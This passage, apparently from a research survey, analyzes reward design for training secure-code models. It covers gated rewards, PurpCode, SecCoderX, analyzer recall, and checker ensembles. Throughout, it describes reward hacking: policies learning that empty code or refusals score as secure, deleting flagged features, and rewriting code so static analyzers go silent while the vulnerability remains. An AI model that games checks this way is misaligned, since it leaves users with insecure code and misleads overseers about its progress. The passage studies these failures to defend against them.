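| Flagged, passes 60% of the tests | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Flagged, passes every test | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Secure, passes 60% of the tests | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Secure, passes every test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three alternatives give the empty program a reward of zero, but each has a drawback. Under the product, a program that works perfectly but draws one alert also earns zero, so the policy gets no credit for learning the task before it learns to do it safely. In the group of eight on the hard task, the secure program would get an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, whether flagged or empty. Without the secure program, all eight rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. That is better than under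 the sum, where the policy would have learned from the same group to write empty programs, but it wastes the compute spent on the group.

The strict gate still rewards progress on functionality, but security counts toward the reward only once a program passes every test. A policy that never passes all the tests on hard tasks therefore never learns to solve those tasks securely.

A gate also works only as well as its tests. The item search with the query deleted returned an empty list and still passed six of its ten tests. Because nothing in it is flagged, it scores 0.60 under both the product and the proportional gate, more than the working but flagged original scores under either. Only the strict gate scores it below the original, at 0.30 against 0.50. The product penalizes empty programs most heavily, but it also favors deletion most, because deleting the flagged feature raises the score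 if even one test still passes.

### PurpCode's all-or-nothing reward

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models on written security rules, then trains them using GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if a response passes every check that applies to it and 0 otherwise. The code security checker is Amazon's CodeGuru, a static analyzer, set to report problems of medium or higher severity.

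Under the original reward rule, the policy learned that an answer without code is always secure. Liu and colleagues then changed the rule for secure-coding tasks so that a response gets the full reward only if it contains code and the code is secure. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because the model should refuse malicious requests and because they consider refusing better than writing vulnerable code. Vulnerable code gets 0.

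Under this rule, refusing can still earn more than writing code. A policy whose code passes CodeGuru 70% of the time on some task earns 0.7 on average by trying and 0.8 by refusing, so writing code earns more only when the pass rate is above 80%. Other parts of the training discourage refusal. The mix includes basic questions about security knowledge, and a language-model judge sorts the answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unsafe answers and appropriate ones. Only appropriate answers earn the reward. Liu and colleagues report that their trained models refused harmless requests less often than before, so the 0.8 reward doesn't seem to have caused widespread refusals.

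Unit tests check the ordinary coding problems in PurpCode's training mix, but they don't appear to check the secure-coding tasks, which Liu and colleagues generated from examples of vulnerable code. On those tasks, a stub that does nothing would get a reward of 1 under the stated rule, more than a refusal gets, because it contains code and raises no alert. To exploit this, the policy would have to write real solutions for ordinary problems and stubs for secure-coding tasks, which may be hard to learn when the prompts look alike. A separate format check catches some nonsense by rejecting responses in which a string of 32 or more characters repeats at least eight times.

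Any all-or-nothing reward makes it more common for a whole group of attempts to earn nothing. Yao and colleagues' untrained 3B and 7B models solved 11.0% of the SecCodePLT+ test tasks both correctly and cleanly. If every attempt at every task had an 11% chance of success, a group of eight would contain no success 39% of the time. For the 0.5B model, which solved 3.7%, the figure would be 74%. Real successes cluster on easy tasks, so the true shares would be higher.

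Liu and colleagues adjust the size of each batch to make up for silent groups. They measure what fraction of the previous batch's prompts produced a mix of rewards, then divide the number of useful prompts they want by that fraction. If they want 64 useful prompts and a quarter of the last batch was useful, the next batch has 256 prompts. This gives the policy a steady signal but requires scoring more programs. The method can't help with a task that the policy never solves, because drawing more prompts doesn't make the task easier.

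### SecCoderX and likeness to the old code

SecCoderX, the framework in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, runs no tests during training because the researchers judged test suites too expensive for its 24,000 training prompts, which cover five languages. They instead compare each new program with the one the untrained model writes for the same prompt, assuming that a similar program does a similar job.

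The reward has four parts:

- r_fmt is 1 if the response puts its code in a code block, and 0 otherwise;
- r_vul is 2 if the learned detector finds the program secure, and 0 otherwise;
- r_len is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits;
- r_ast, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two syntax trees are.

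They combine as

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

The last term, the interaction term, gives a large bonus only to programs that are both secure and close to the old length. The table applies the formula to six cases.

| Program | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, same length and structure as the old one | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Secure, same length, unrelated structure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
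| Insecure copy of the old program | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Insecure, twice as long, half similar | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Secure, twice as long, half similar | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −5 |

Empty code now scores below an insecure copy, so the formula no longer favors it. Off-task code of the right length still gets at least 6 of 8 points, because only r_ast, which is worth 2 points, distinguishes it from a faithful repair.

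A secure rewrite that restructures a program and more than doubles its length scores below an insecure program of the same length, and far below an unchanged insecure copy. The interaction term multiplies the length penalty by the security reward, so the penalty is larger for secure programs. It is also larger for programs that resemble the original. For example, if a ten-line calculator calls `eval`, a safe version needs its own code for evaluating expressions, and any safe version over 15 lines would earn less than leaving `eval` in place.

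The researchers set the limits this way because most security fixes add a little code, such as an extra condition or an error handler. The item search fits this pattern, since its fix changes one line, but replacing `eval` does not. The old program may also have been broken, in which case keeping the new one similar to it preserves the bugs.

The researchers evaluated SecCoderX with the Effective Safety Rate (ESR), which averages programs' functional scores across tasks and counts insecure programs as zero. They averaged ESR over two benchmarks, CWEval and CyberSecEval. A language model graded functionality on CyberSecEval.

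| Model | ESR before, both benchmarks | ESR after | ESR before, CWEval only | ESR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.96 | 21.94 | 18.96 | 18.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.44 | 31.91 | 30.39 | 34.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.45 | 35.82 | 32.91 | 34.31 |

These gains are small, but they improve on two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, which lowered the 7B model's average to about 20. The result is weaker on CWEval alone, where tests check whether the code works. CodeLlama got slightly worse there, and the 7B model's gain equals fewer than two of the 119 tasks.

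An ablation, apparently on the 7B model, removed one part of the reward at a time. Removing the length term lowered the share of secure programs by 5.7 points and raised functionality by 0.8 points. If the term had been preventing many empty programs, its removal should have had the opposite effect. The researchers suspect that without a length limit the policy had too many kinds of program to explore. The experiment doesn't show the length term preventing vacuous passes, perhaps because five epochs at a low learning rate gave the policy little time to find them.

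Removing the syntax-tree term freed the policy from the old program structure. Security rose by 2.0 points and functionality fell by 5.6, and the two effects roughly cancelled, with ESR rising by 0.5. The averages don't separate tasks with a one-line fix from tasks that need new code, where the length limit would do the most harm.

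## Rewriting code until the analyzer goes silent while the flaw remains

In the third form of gaming, the model rewrites flagged code into a form that no rule matches, leaving a silenced flaw: the program still does its job, but the attack still works. An item search with a silenced flaw would return the right items and raise no alert, but anyone who typed the attack string would still get everybody's items. Functional tests catch deleted features and empty programs, as long as the tests cover what is missing. A functional gate does not protect against silenced flaws, because a program with one passes every functional test and collects the full security reward.

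### Why rules leave room

A rule describes what dangerous code tends to look like, but the danger lies in what the code does when it runs. Programmers can write the same behavior in many ways, and the author of a rule can anticipate only some of them. Rules therefore miss flaws for several reasons:

- Fixed patterns: code that builds the same database command in an unforeseen shape raises no alert from Bandit or Semgrep.
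- Fixed lists: taint analysis misses a database call made through a library that its list of sinks omits.
- Lost data flows: the analyzer has to follow a value through every step between source and sink, and it can lose the connection if the value leaves the program and returns later, for example through a file.

A rule's author can close a gap by making the rule match more code, but the rule will then also flag more safe code. Every usable analyzer therefore has some gaps.

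Other flaws escape the analyzer without any rewriting. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, point out that a flaw often consists of something missing. Their example is a program that hashes passwords without a salt, which is random data that makes equal passwords produce different hashes. The program passes its unit tests, and there may be no suspicious line for a rule to match. This is a blind spot in the analyzer rather than a case of silencing it, because the analyzer never raised an alert for the model to remove.

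### A user's script that CodeQL passed

Dai and colleagues show a program with a flaw that CodeQL missed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the program with CodeGuard+ steering its choice of tokens. The task was to run a user-supplied backup script and log its start time, end time and exit status. The program checks that the file exists, then passes its name to `bash` as a separate item in an argument list.

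Passing a command as a list of arguments is a common defense against command injection (CWE-78), because any commands hidden in the file name remain part of the name. But `bash` runs whatever the file contains, and the program never checks the contents. An attacker who can choose the script can therefore run any command. CodeQL reported nothing with either its default rules or GitHub's extended rules for CWE-78.

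CodeQL may have passed the code because the call looks like the recommended fix. The danger depends on who supplies the script, which the code doesn't show. Some reviewers would also accept the code, since the task asks the program to run whatever script it receives. A safer version could accept only scripts from an approved folder. Dai and colleagues don't show an earlier version that CodeQL flagged, so the example demonstrates a blind spot in the analyzer rather than a silenced flaw.

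### What eight samples would teach a policy

Training could teach a model to exploit such gaps routinely. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for a task, and the trainer scores them with the two-term reward at λ = 0.5, giving a mean reward of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.24.

| Programs in the group | r_func | r_sec | r | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 that work but draw an alert | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.77 |
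| 1 that is broken and draws no alert | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.77 |
| 1 with a true repair | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.29 |
| 2 with a silent rewrite | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.29 |

The true repair and the two rewrites that only silence the analyzer get the same advantage, so the rewrites receive two thirds of the positive reinforcement. A strict functional gate would lower the broken program's reward to zero, but the other three programs would still tie for the top score, each with an advantage of +1.13.

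If the updates changed only how often the policy writes each of these programs, repairs and rewrites would grow at the same rate, leaving two rewrites for every repair. By the end of training, a third of the programs would be secure and two thirds would be insecure but unflagged. The checker's pass rate would rise from 50% to 100%, while the share of programs that are both working and secure would rise from 12.5% to 33%. Silent rewrites can therefore make a checker badly overstate progress even while security improves. Security would fall only if rewrites spread faster than repairs, perhaps because rewrites are easier to write on new tasks or because the checker flags some of the repairs.

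The example assumes that the group contains a repair, which may be optimistic. Rahman and colleagues collected several samples per task from each of 12 models. For 86% of the working but insecure programs, every other sample from the same model at the same settings was also insecure. If the one repair in the example were instead a fifth flagged program, each rewrite would get an advantage of +1.73, and no secure program would get a positive advantage.

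### How much insecure code raises no alert

Lunghi and colleagues measured how often analyzers miss insecure programs that their three models wrote without guidance. On SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit flagged 5.6% of the working but insecure programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 5.3% of those by Qwen2.5-72B and 4.2% of those by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Even a method that fixed every flagged flaw would leave more than 94% of these programs insecure.

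The table pools the three models, with counts calculated from the published percentages, and adds the results from Rahman and colleagues. They ran four analyzers, including Semgrep and Bandit, and counted only alerts that matched the type of weakness each task tested. All the programs in the table work.

| Tasks | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 26 of 531 (4.9%) | 7 of 198 (3.5%) |
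| BaxBench | 46 of 117 (39.3%) | 46 of 128 (35.9%) |
| RiskyPy | 199 of 231 (86.1%) | 169 of 214 (79.0%) |
| The 899 tasks in *SPLASH* | 15% of 14,495 | 12% of about 24,300 |

The analyzers' recall ranges from 5% to 86% across the sets, mostly because they raise alerts far more often on some tasks than on others. Recall on RiskyPy is high because its creators selected tasks that draw alerts. On every set, the analyzers flagged insecure programs only slightly more often than secure ones.

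If alerts were as rare in training as on SecEvalPlus, the security reward would cancel out in most groups of eight. The policy would instead have a constant incentive to remove alerts, many of them false, if they were as common as on RiskyPy.

Rahman and colleagues also tested analyzers as a way to choose between samples, a form of optimization that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each set contained up to six working programs for the same task, with at least one secure and one insecure. Picking the program with the fewest matching alerts gave a secure one 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random pick. Many programs in a set probably had the same number of alerts, which would leave the choice to chance. The programs in a GRPO group are also written for the same task, so a reward based on these analyzers would often distinguish them just as poorly.

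### Silenced flaws under Steering

Steering guides a fixed model with Semgrep's alerts. Lunghi and colleagues report its results by pairing each program with each rule that interrupted it, and the table shows how many of these pairs ended with the alert gone and the program working.

| Model | All pairs | Silenced | Solved | Silenced as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 106 | 9 (8.5%) | 1 (0.9%) | 90% |
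| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 354 | 28 (7.9%) | 64 (18.1%) | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 320 | 20 (6.2%) | 15 (4.7%) | 57% |

On RiskyPy alone, between 8.6% and 12.1% of pairs were silenced, depending on the model. These rates look low because most pairs ended in other ways, often with the alert still there or the program broken. The last column covers only pairs in which the unguided program worked but was insecure, and the guided program worked and no longer triggered the alert. Across the three models, the guided program was still insecure in 57 of these 137 pairs.

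A silenced pair can also contain a real fix alongside a different flaw, and the per-rule results suggest this happened often. The rule against Python's standard XML parser accounts for 34 of the 57 silenced pairs. Switching to the hardened parser removes that weakness, so in most of those 34 pairs the remaining flaw was probably elsewhere in the program.

Hidden flaws are more plausible for rules whose fix means restructuring code, such as those against `eval` and against running commands through a shell. Four such rules account for 14 of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's silenced pairs and 32 of its solved ones. For `eval`, the model silenced 6 of 33 cases, whereas Qwen2.5-72B silenced 1 of 63 and broke the program far more often. A stronger model that fails to fix a flaw may be more likely to leave the program working, so functional tests won't catch the failure. This is only a hypothesis, because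 the numbers are small and the pairs come from repeated runs on the same tasks.

### Alert-free programs and an independent judge

The same study defined success on RiskyPy in two ways. Under the first definition, a program must work and raise no alert from Semgrep or Bandit. Under the second, it must work and a language-model judge must rate it as secure. Each table cell gives the change in the success rate under the first definition, then under the second, in percentage points relative to the same model without guidance.

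| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP | +27.4 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 | +27.9 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +48.4 / +9.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +12.3 / −6.8 | +28.8 / +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +47.0 / +11.9 | +25.1 / −4.1 |

All 12 increases in the alert-free share were statistically significant, but only FDSP and Steering with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash significantly increased the share judged secure. On average, the alert-free share rose by 30.5 points and the share judged secure by 0.4 points. These figures exclude PromSec, which lowered both shares for all three models.

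Much of this gap could come from harmless rewriting of code that triggered false alarms, which are common on RiskyPy. For the two Qwen models, however, the published shares show that harmless rewriting doesn't explain all of it. With FDSP and Semgrep, 34 of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's 73 programs worked and raised no alert. The judge rated only 20 of the 73 as both working and secure, so at least 14 of those 34 must have been insecure, compared with 6 without guidance.

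The same subtraction gives a minimum for each method. The table shows the percentage of all programs that work, raise no alert and are insecure according to the judge.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Comment | at least 11.0 | at least 12.7 |
| Steering | at least 11.0 | at least 13.7 |
| FDSP | at least 17.8 | at least 16.4 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | at least 19.2 | at least 18.8 |

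Working, insecure programs that the analyzers passed therefore became more common under all four methods, and about twice as common under FDSP. Harmless rewriting can't explain this, because it produces secure programs. Some of these programs may still contain the flaw that triggered the alert, while others may fix it but contain a second flaw. Either way, a developer who relied on the analyzers would accept more insecure code than before. The subtraction gives no minimum for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, because the judge rated more of its programs as working and secure than the analyzers passed.

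These results all depend on the judge. To check it, two software engineers rated 50 programs and agreed on only 66% of them. One rated 30 secure and the other 17, so the share of insecure programs depends heavily on how strict the standard is. By a lenient standard, some of the alert-free programs judged insecure would count as secure. On the 33 programs where the engineers agreed, the judge gave the same answer 85% of the time.

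Random errors by the judge would also make real improvements look smaller. If it misjudged 15% of programs in each direction, a true gain of 20 points would show up as 14. RiskyPy also has only 73 tasks, too few to confirm a modest gain, so the ten non-significant comparisons don't prove that the methods failed. But judging errors of this size couldn't shrink an average gain of 30 points to almost nothing.

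The benchmarks with executable security tests can't replace the judge here, because SecEvalPlus produces too few alerts and the most common alert on BaxBench is a false alarm about a network setting the benchmark requires.

### A warning without a count

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, none of which uses reinforcement learning. They changed PromSec's input programs in nine ways, for example by adding code that never runs or comments that recommend skipping certificate checks. Each change raised the share of PromSec's output that passed Bandit, the only checker in this part of the study, from 88% to between 90% and 98%.

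The researchers suggest that harder inputs lead to more rounds of repair. They also warn that some fixes may satisfy the rules while leaving the vulnerability in place, though this is unconfirmed without an independent test of security or function.

A second experiment, on CodeSecEval (the collection that includes SecEvalPlus), did include tests. CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but only 13.3% passed the functional and security tests. Most of that gap comes from the 60.0% of programs that didn't run correctly, which isn't evidence of silenced flaws. The tests rejected the other 26.7% as insecure, but some of these also had functional failures, so working programs with a flaw that CodeQL missed made up at most about a quarter of the total.

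The figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 15.5% of PromSec's programs passed the same tests and also satisfied CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o, which is impossible if only 13.3% passed the tests. The study is good evidence that analyzers overrate broken code, but weak evidence about how often models hide flaws.

### Surface features and learned detectors

Learned detectors don't match code against written rules, but a policy may still be able to satisfy them without removing the flaw. They learn whatever features separated vulnerable from safe code in their training data, including ones unrelated to security. Yu and colleagues left out two datasets because program length alone largely predicted whether code was vulnerable.

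Comments are another such feature. Rahman and colleagues remove them before their auditing model reads a program, so the model can't rely on a comment's claim that the code prevents an attack. Lunghi and colleagues used a judge that reads source code, and their Comment method leaves notes in the program promising to avoid the flagged issue. It is unknown whether those notes influenced the judge.

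Language-model judges can also flag flaws that aren't in the program. When Dai and colleagues checked 42 verdicts by hand, they found that Qwen2.5-72B had misclassified 18 of the 21 secure programs as vulnerable, and that Llama 3.3-70B had classified every program as vulnerable. In one case, Qwen's output described a program leaking secrets through its logs, although the program didn't log anything. A policy trained with such a judge could increase its reward by changing features that affect the verdict but not the program's security.

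The detector in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* learned, partly from examples by GPT-4.1, to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This was meant to base the verdict on analysis instead of pattern matching. The detector looks only for the type of weakness specified in the training prompt, which makes its task easier, but a policy may then go unpenalized for other flaws in the same program.

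### Whether training would make it a habit

Results from fixed models show that alerts can disappear while programs stay insecure. It is an inference that reinforcement learning would teach a policy to evade an analyzer and to keep doing so on new tasks. Le and colleagues warn that static analysis can reward superficial rewrites that silence an alert. They cite Tessa and colleagues, among others, who raised the concern without counting any cases. In Le and colleagues' own training runs, held-out scores fell at 3B while the rewards from two weak checkers kept rising. But a score for a whole policy can't show whether its programs hide flaws, contain bugs or fail for some other reason.

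Two other training studies don't settle whether models learn to silence an analyzer without fixing the flaw. Yao and colleagues' small policy, trained partly with a static detector, learned to write parameterized queries, which do fix SQL injection. Sijwali and Saha designed their reward to give working code a lower score if it had serious Bandit findings, so silencing an alert could have raised the score. But Bandit found nothing in their model's programs even before reinforcement learning, so there were no alerts to silence.

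A direct experiment would use two versions of the same analyzer, one that catches every form of a weakness the researchers had chosen and one that misses a single form. The researchers would train one policy on each version, with the same starting model, tasks and random seeds, and a third policy on unit tests alone. They would then give all three new tasks and attack the resulting programs with tests written for that weakness. If the policy trained with the gap wrote the missed form more often than the other two, the reward must have caused the difference.

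Evaluators should count the working programs that are insecure but raise no alert. The analyzer's recall would be misleading, because it also falls when a policy actually fixes every flaw the analyzer flags and leaves the rest. Reviewers who don't know which policy wrote each program should also compare samples from before and after training to check whether the flagged weakness remains.

The researchers could then close the gap and continue training. If the policy started to write real repairs, a better rule could correct the evasion. If it moved on to another gap, each new rule would only redirect it.

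## Combining several checkers

A policy that has learned to exploit the gaps in one checker may find it harder to exploit several checkers with different gaps. The argument for combining them has three steps:

- checkers differ in the flaws they miss;
- a rewrite that gets past one checker therefore won't get past all of them;
- a reward that combines their verdicts is therefore harder to game.

Fairly good evidence supports combining checkers that work in different ways, such as one that reads code and one that runs it, but little evidence supports adding a second analyzer that resembles the first.

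### Misses and false alarms in combination

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of insecure programs, and a program fails if either checker flags it. If their misses are independent, an insecure program gets past both in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If they miss the same programs, the pair still misses 30%. Between these cases, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

where m is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.5 the pair misses 19.5%, so it has lost half the benefit of independence.

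Flagging a program when either checker flags it can increase false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 20% of secure programs, the pair flags 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% when the errors are independent and 20% when both checkers wrongly flag the same programs.

| Checkers | Insecure programs that pass (%) | Secure programs that fail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 20 |
| Two, independent errors | 9 | 36 |
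| Three, independent errors | 2.7 | 48.8 |
| Any number, identical errors | 30 | 20 |

Once only 10 in 100 programs are insecure, one checker correctly flags 7 of them and wrongly flags 18 secure ones. Three independent checkers together correctly flag about 10 programs and wrongly flag about 44.

These rates describe ordinary programs, but training reinforces the insecure programs that pass. If all eight programs in a GRPO group are insecure, at least one passes a single checker 94% of the time, and at least one passes both of two independent checkers 53% of the time. A second checker therefore delays the discovery of insecure patterns that both checkers miss but doesn't prevent it. Static analyzers are also deterministic, so a pattern that both miss keeps earning the full reward.

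### How much real checkers overlap

Dai and colleagues checked 21 vulnerable and 21 secure programs by hand. Mistral-7B had written the programs for SecCodePLT+ tasks with the help of SVEN. The table compares the verdicts of five checkers on them.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs missed | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 19 | 0 |
| Bandit | 18 | 2 |
| Bearer | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 1 | 18 |
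| Llama 3.3-70B as judge | 0 | 21 |

According to the paper's introduction, CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code, but in this sample it missed 90%. The 20% figure may reflect the gap between analyzers on the full benchmarks, where Bearer and Bandit passed roughly 25 percentage points fewer programs than CodeQL for most models. That gap is based on alerts, not confirmed flaws. The 90% is also rough because the sample covers only one model with one method.

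Dai and colleagues don't report how far the misses overlap, but their counts show that the three analyzers together caught between 9 of the 21 vulnerable programs, if Bearer's catches include all the others, and 14, if each analyzer caught different programs. Failing a program on any alert would therefore miss between 7 and 12 vulnerable programs, at least a third of them, and wrongly fail between 6 and 8 secure ones.

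Adding a language-model judge to this rule would make it useless. Llama flagged every program, so every program would fail and the security reward would cancel out within each group. Dai and colleagues left both judges out of their combined security measure because the judges raised false alarms.

The analyzers detect different kinds of weakness. Dai and colleagues ran them on BigCodeBench programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder after fine-tuning with SafeCoder. CodeQL passed 98.8% of the programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. Bearer raised 200 alerts for broken or risky cryptography, and Bandit raised none in two categories of weak hashing where CodeQL or Bearer did.

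### Rewrites that pass two analyzers at once

Lunghi and colleagues show how a second analyzer's findings change when a fixed model revises its code using the first analyzer's reports. They ran the repair loop FDSP on RiskyPy twice, once with Bandit's reports and once with Semgrep's, and ran both analyzers on the final programs. Each cell gives the percentage of final programs that Semgrep flagged, then the percentage that Bandit flagged.

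| Model | No guidance | FDSP with Bandit | FDSP with Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 74.0 / 74.0 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 90.0 / 90.0 | 28.8 / 24.7 | 19.2 / 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.9 / 74.9 | 8.2 / 8.2 | 9.6 / 9.6 |

Revising code to satisfy one analyzer lowered the other's flag rate almost as much. Lunghi and colleagues point out that the two analyzers, Bandit and Semgrep, share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks: `eval`, unsafe deserialization with `pickle`, shell commands and XML parsing. They therefore treat the fall in Bandit's flag rate under Semgrep's guidance as weak evidence that the guidance generalizes.

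Semgrep and Bandit together left 10% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's unguided programs unflagged. Two independent analyzers that each flagged 90% would have left 1%. For every guided method on RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and passed both analyzers equals the share that worked and passed Semgrep. Bandit therefore never flagged a working program that Semgrep had passed, and adding it to a Semgrep-based reward would have changed nothing for those programs. Semgrep and Bandit may overlap less on other benchmarks, because RiskyPy contains only tasks that draw alerts.

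The two analyzers disagree far more on BaxBench, but disagreement between checkers helps only if they catch different real flaws. Semgrep flagged 34.1% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's unguided applications and Bandit flagged 0.8%, but Semgrep's most frequent alert is the false alarm about the network address. Of all the applications, 65.1% worked and passed Bandit, but only 43.3% worked and passed both analyzers.

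PromSec's Bandit-driven repair loop is a more promising case for combining checkers. On SecCodePLT+, the loop improved Bandit's verdicts on programs by DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, but Dai and colleagues found that Bearer's verdicts got worse. A reward that included Bearer would at least have reflected that decline.

Analyzers with different techniques can still share blind spots. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B solve 424 security-sensitive Python tasks and checked the code with Bandit and CodeQL. They also read programs that neither tool had flagged. Some ran database queries that the user controlled, some compared passwords in a way that leaked information through timing, and some opened an interactive Python console, where the user could run any code without the program calling `eval` or `exec`. Urmi and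 colleagues treat these as security-relevant patterns, not as proof that the tools failed. Nobody had optimized the code against the tools, so a policy could produce such programs without searching for them.

Empty files and deleted features leave nothing for any analyzer to flag, so adding more analyzers doesn't help against them. Some ways of combining analyzers can make the problem worse.

### Average, majority, minimum and veto

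A combination rule is conservative if it gives a low score to a program on which the checkers disagree. This matters because a program that exploits one checker's gap usually produces just such a disagreement. Four simple rules are:

- average: the mean of the checkers' scores;
- majority: a pass if more than half of the checkers pass the program;
- minimum: the lowest of the checkers' scores;
- any-alert veto: a fail if any checker raises an alert.

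With pass-or-fail verdicts, the minimum and the veto are the same rule. The table gives the mean security reward under each rule for three checkers with independent errors, each missing 30% of insecure programs and wrongly flagging 20% of secure ones. The last column is the reward for a rewrite that two of the three checkers wrongly pass.

| Rule | Insecure program | Secure program | Rewrite that fools two |
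|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Majority | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Minimum or veto | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0 |

The majority rule separates secure from insecure code best on ordinary programs, but once two checkers share a gap, it is the weakest rule against a policy that searches for gaps. Averaging the checkers' scores gives insecure programs the same mean reward as a single checker would, whether or not the checkers' errors are independent. Averaging is not conservative, because a program that fools any one checker still gets part of the reward.

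Suppose a group has eight working programs and two checkers. Both checkers flag five of the programs, one checker passes two rewrites that are still insecure, and both pass one true repair. With λ = 0.5, the advantages are:

| Programs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that both checkers flag | −0.71 | −0.38 |
| 2 insecure rewrites that fool one checker | +0.71 | −0.38 |
| 1 true repair | +2.12 | +2.65 |

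Averaging makes the insecure rewrites more common, while taking the minimum makes them rarer. If a sixth flagged program replaced the repair, averaging would give each rewrite an advantage of +1.73. Taking the minimum would give every program the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing about security.

Taking the minimum of the checkers' scores gives this protection but also causes more false alarms. Under the two-term reward, the item search with its query deleted earns 0.80. A working repair averages 0.90 with one checker that wrongly flags 20% of secure programs, but only 0.76 when any of three such checkers can veto it. The deletion then earns more than the repair, so a veto needs a functional gate, or it may push the policy from hiding flaws to deleting features.

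Graded scores also make checkers harder to combine. SecCodePRM's block scores run from −1 to 1, while a static detector usually returns 0 or 1. Without rescaling, the minimum of the two would be SecCodePRM's score for every program the detector passes, and the detector would affect only the programs it flags.

### Ensembles of learned reward models

Most experiments on combined rewards involve chat assistants, where an ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five. They trained the five models on the same data with different random seeds. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they also ran a version with 25% of the training labels flipped.

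They compared the mean, the minimum and a third rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R = mean(R_i) − λ_u · variance(R_i)

Here R_i is the score from member i and λ_u sets the size of the penalty. They warn that the mean is not conservative, because the policy can still exploit a member that overestimates an answer. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overestimate.

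Their best-of-n tests kept the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. The gold score never declined with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules still ended with a higher gold score than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning with PPO. The two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot.

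With pass-or-fail checkers, the disagreement penalty needs a much larger weight. If one of two checkers passes a program and the other fails it, the mean score is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. The reward is the mean minus λ_u times the variance, so with λ_u = 0.5, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n, the program still gets 0.375. Its reward falls to zero only when λ_u reaches 2.

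Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. The pretrained models differed only in their random seed. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but on two of the three tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate answers was best. Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning proceeded. Two checkers with similar accuracy before training may therefore fail in different ways under optimization.

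Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. Both kinds beat a single model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because the members still shared some errors. For example, assistants overused formulaic answer formats, and the whole ensemble rewarded them for it. Taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, so a conservative rule is not necessarily the best.

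Later work mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small scoring heads on one shared model, which reduced the decline in the gold score under PPO. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that members with their own small sets of adapted weights resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their scoring heads. This fits the finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members share less.

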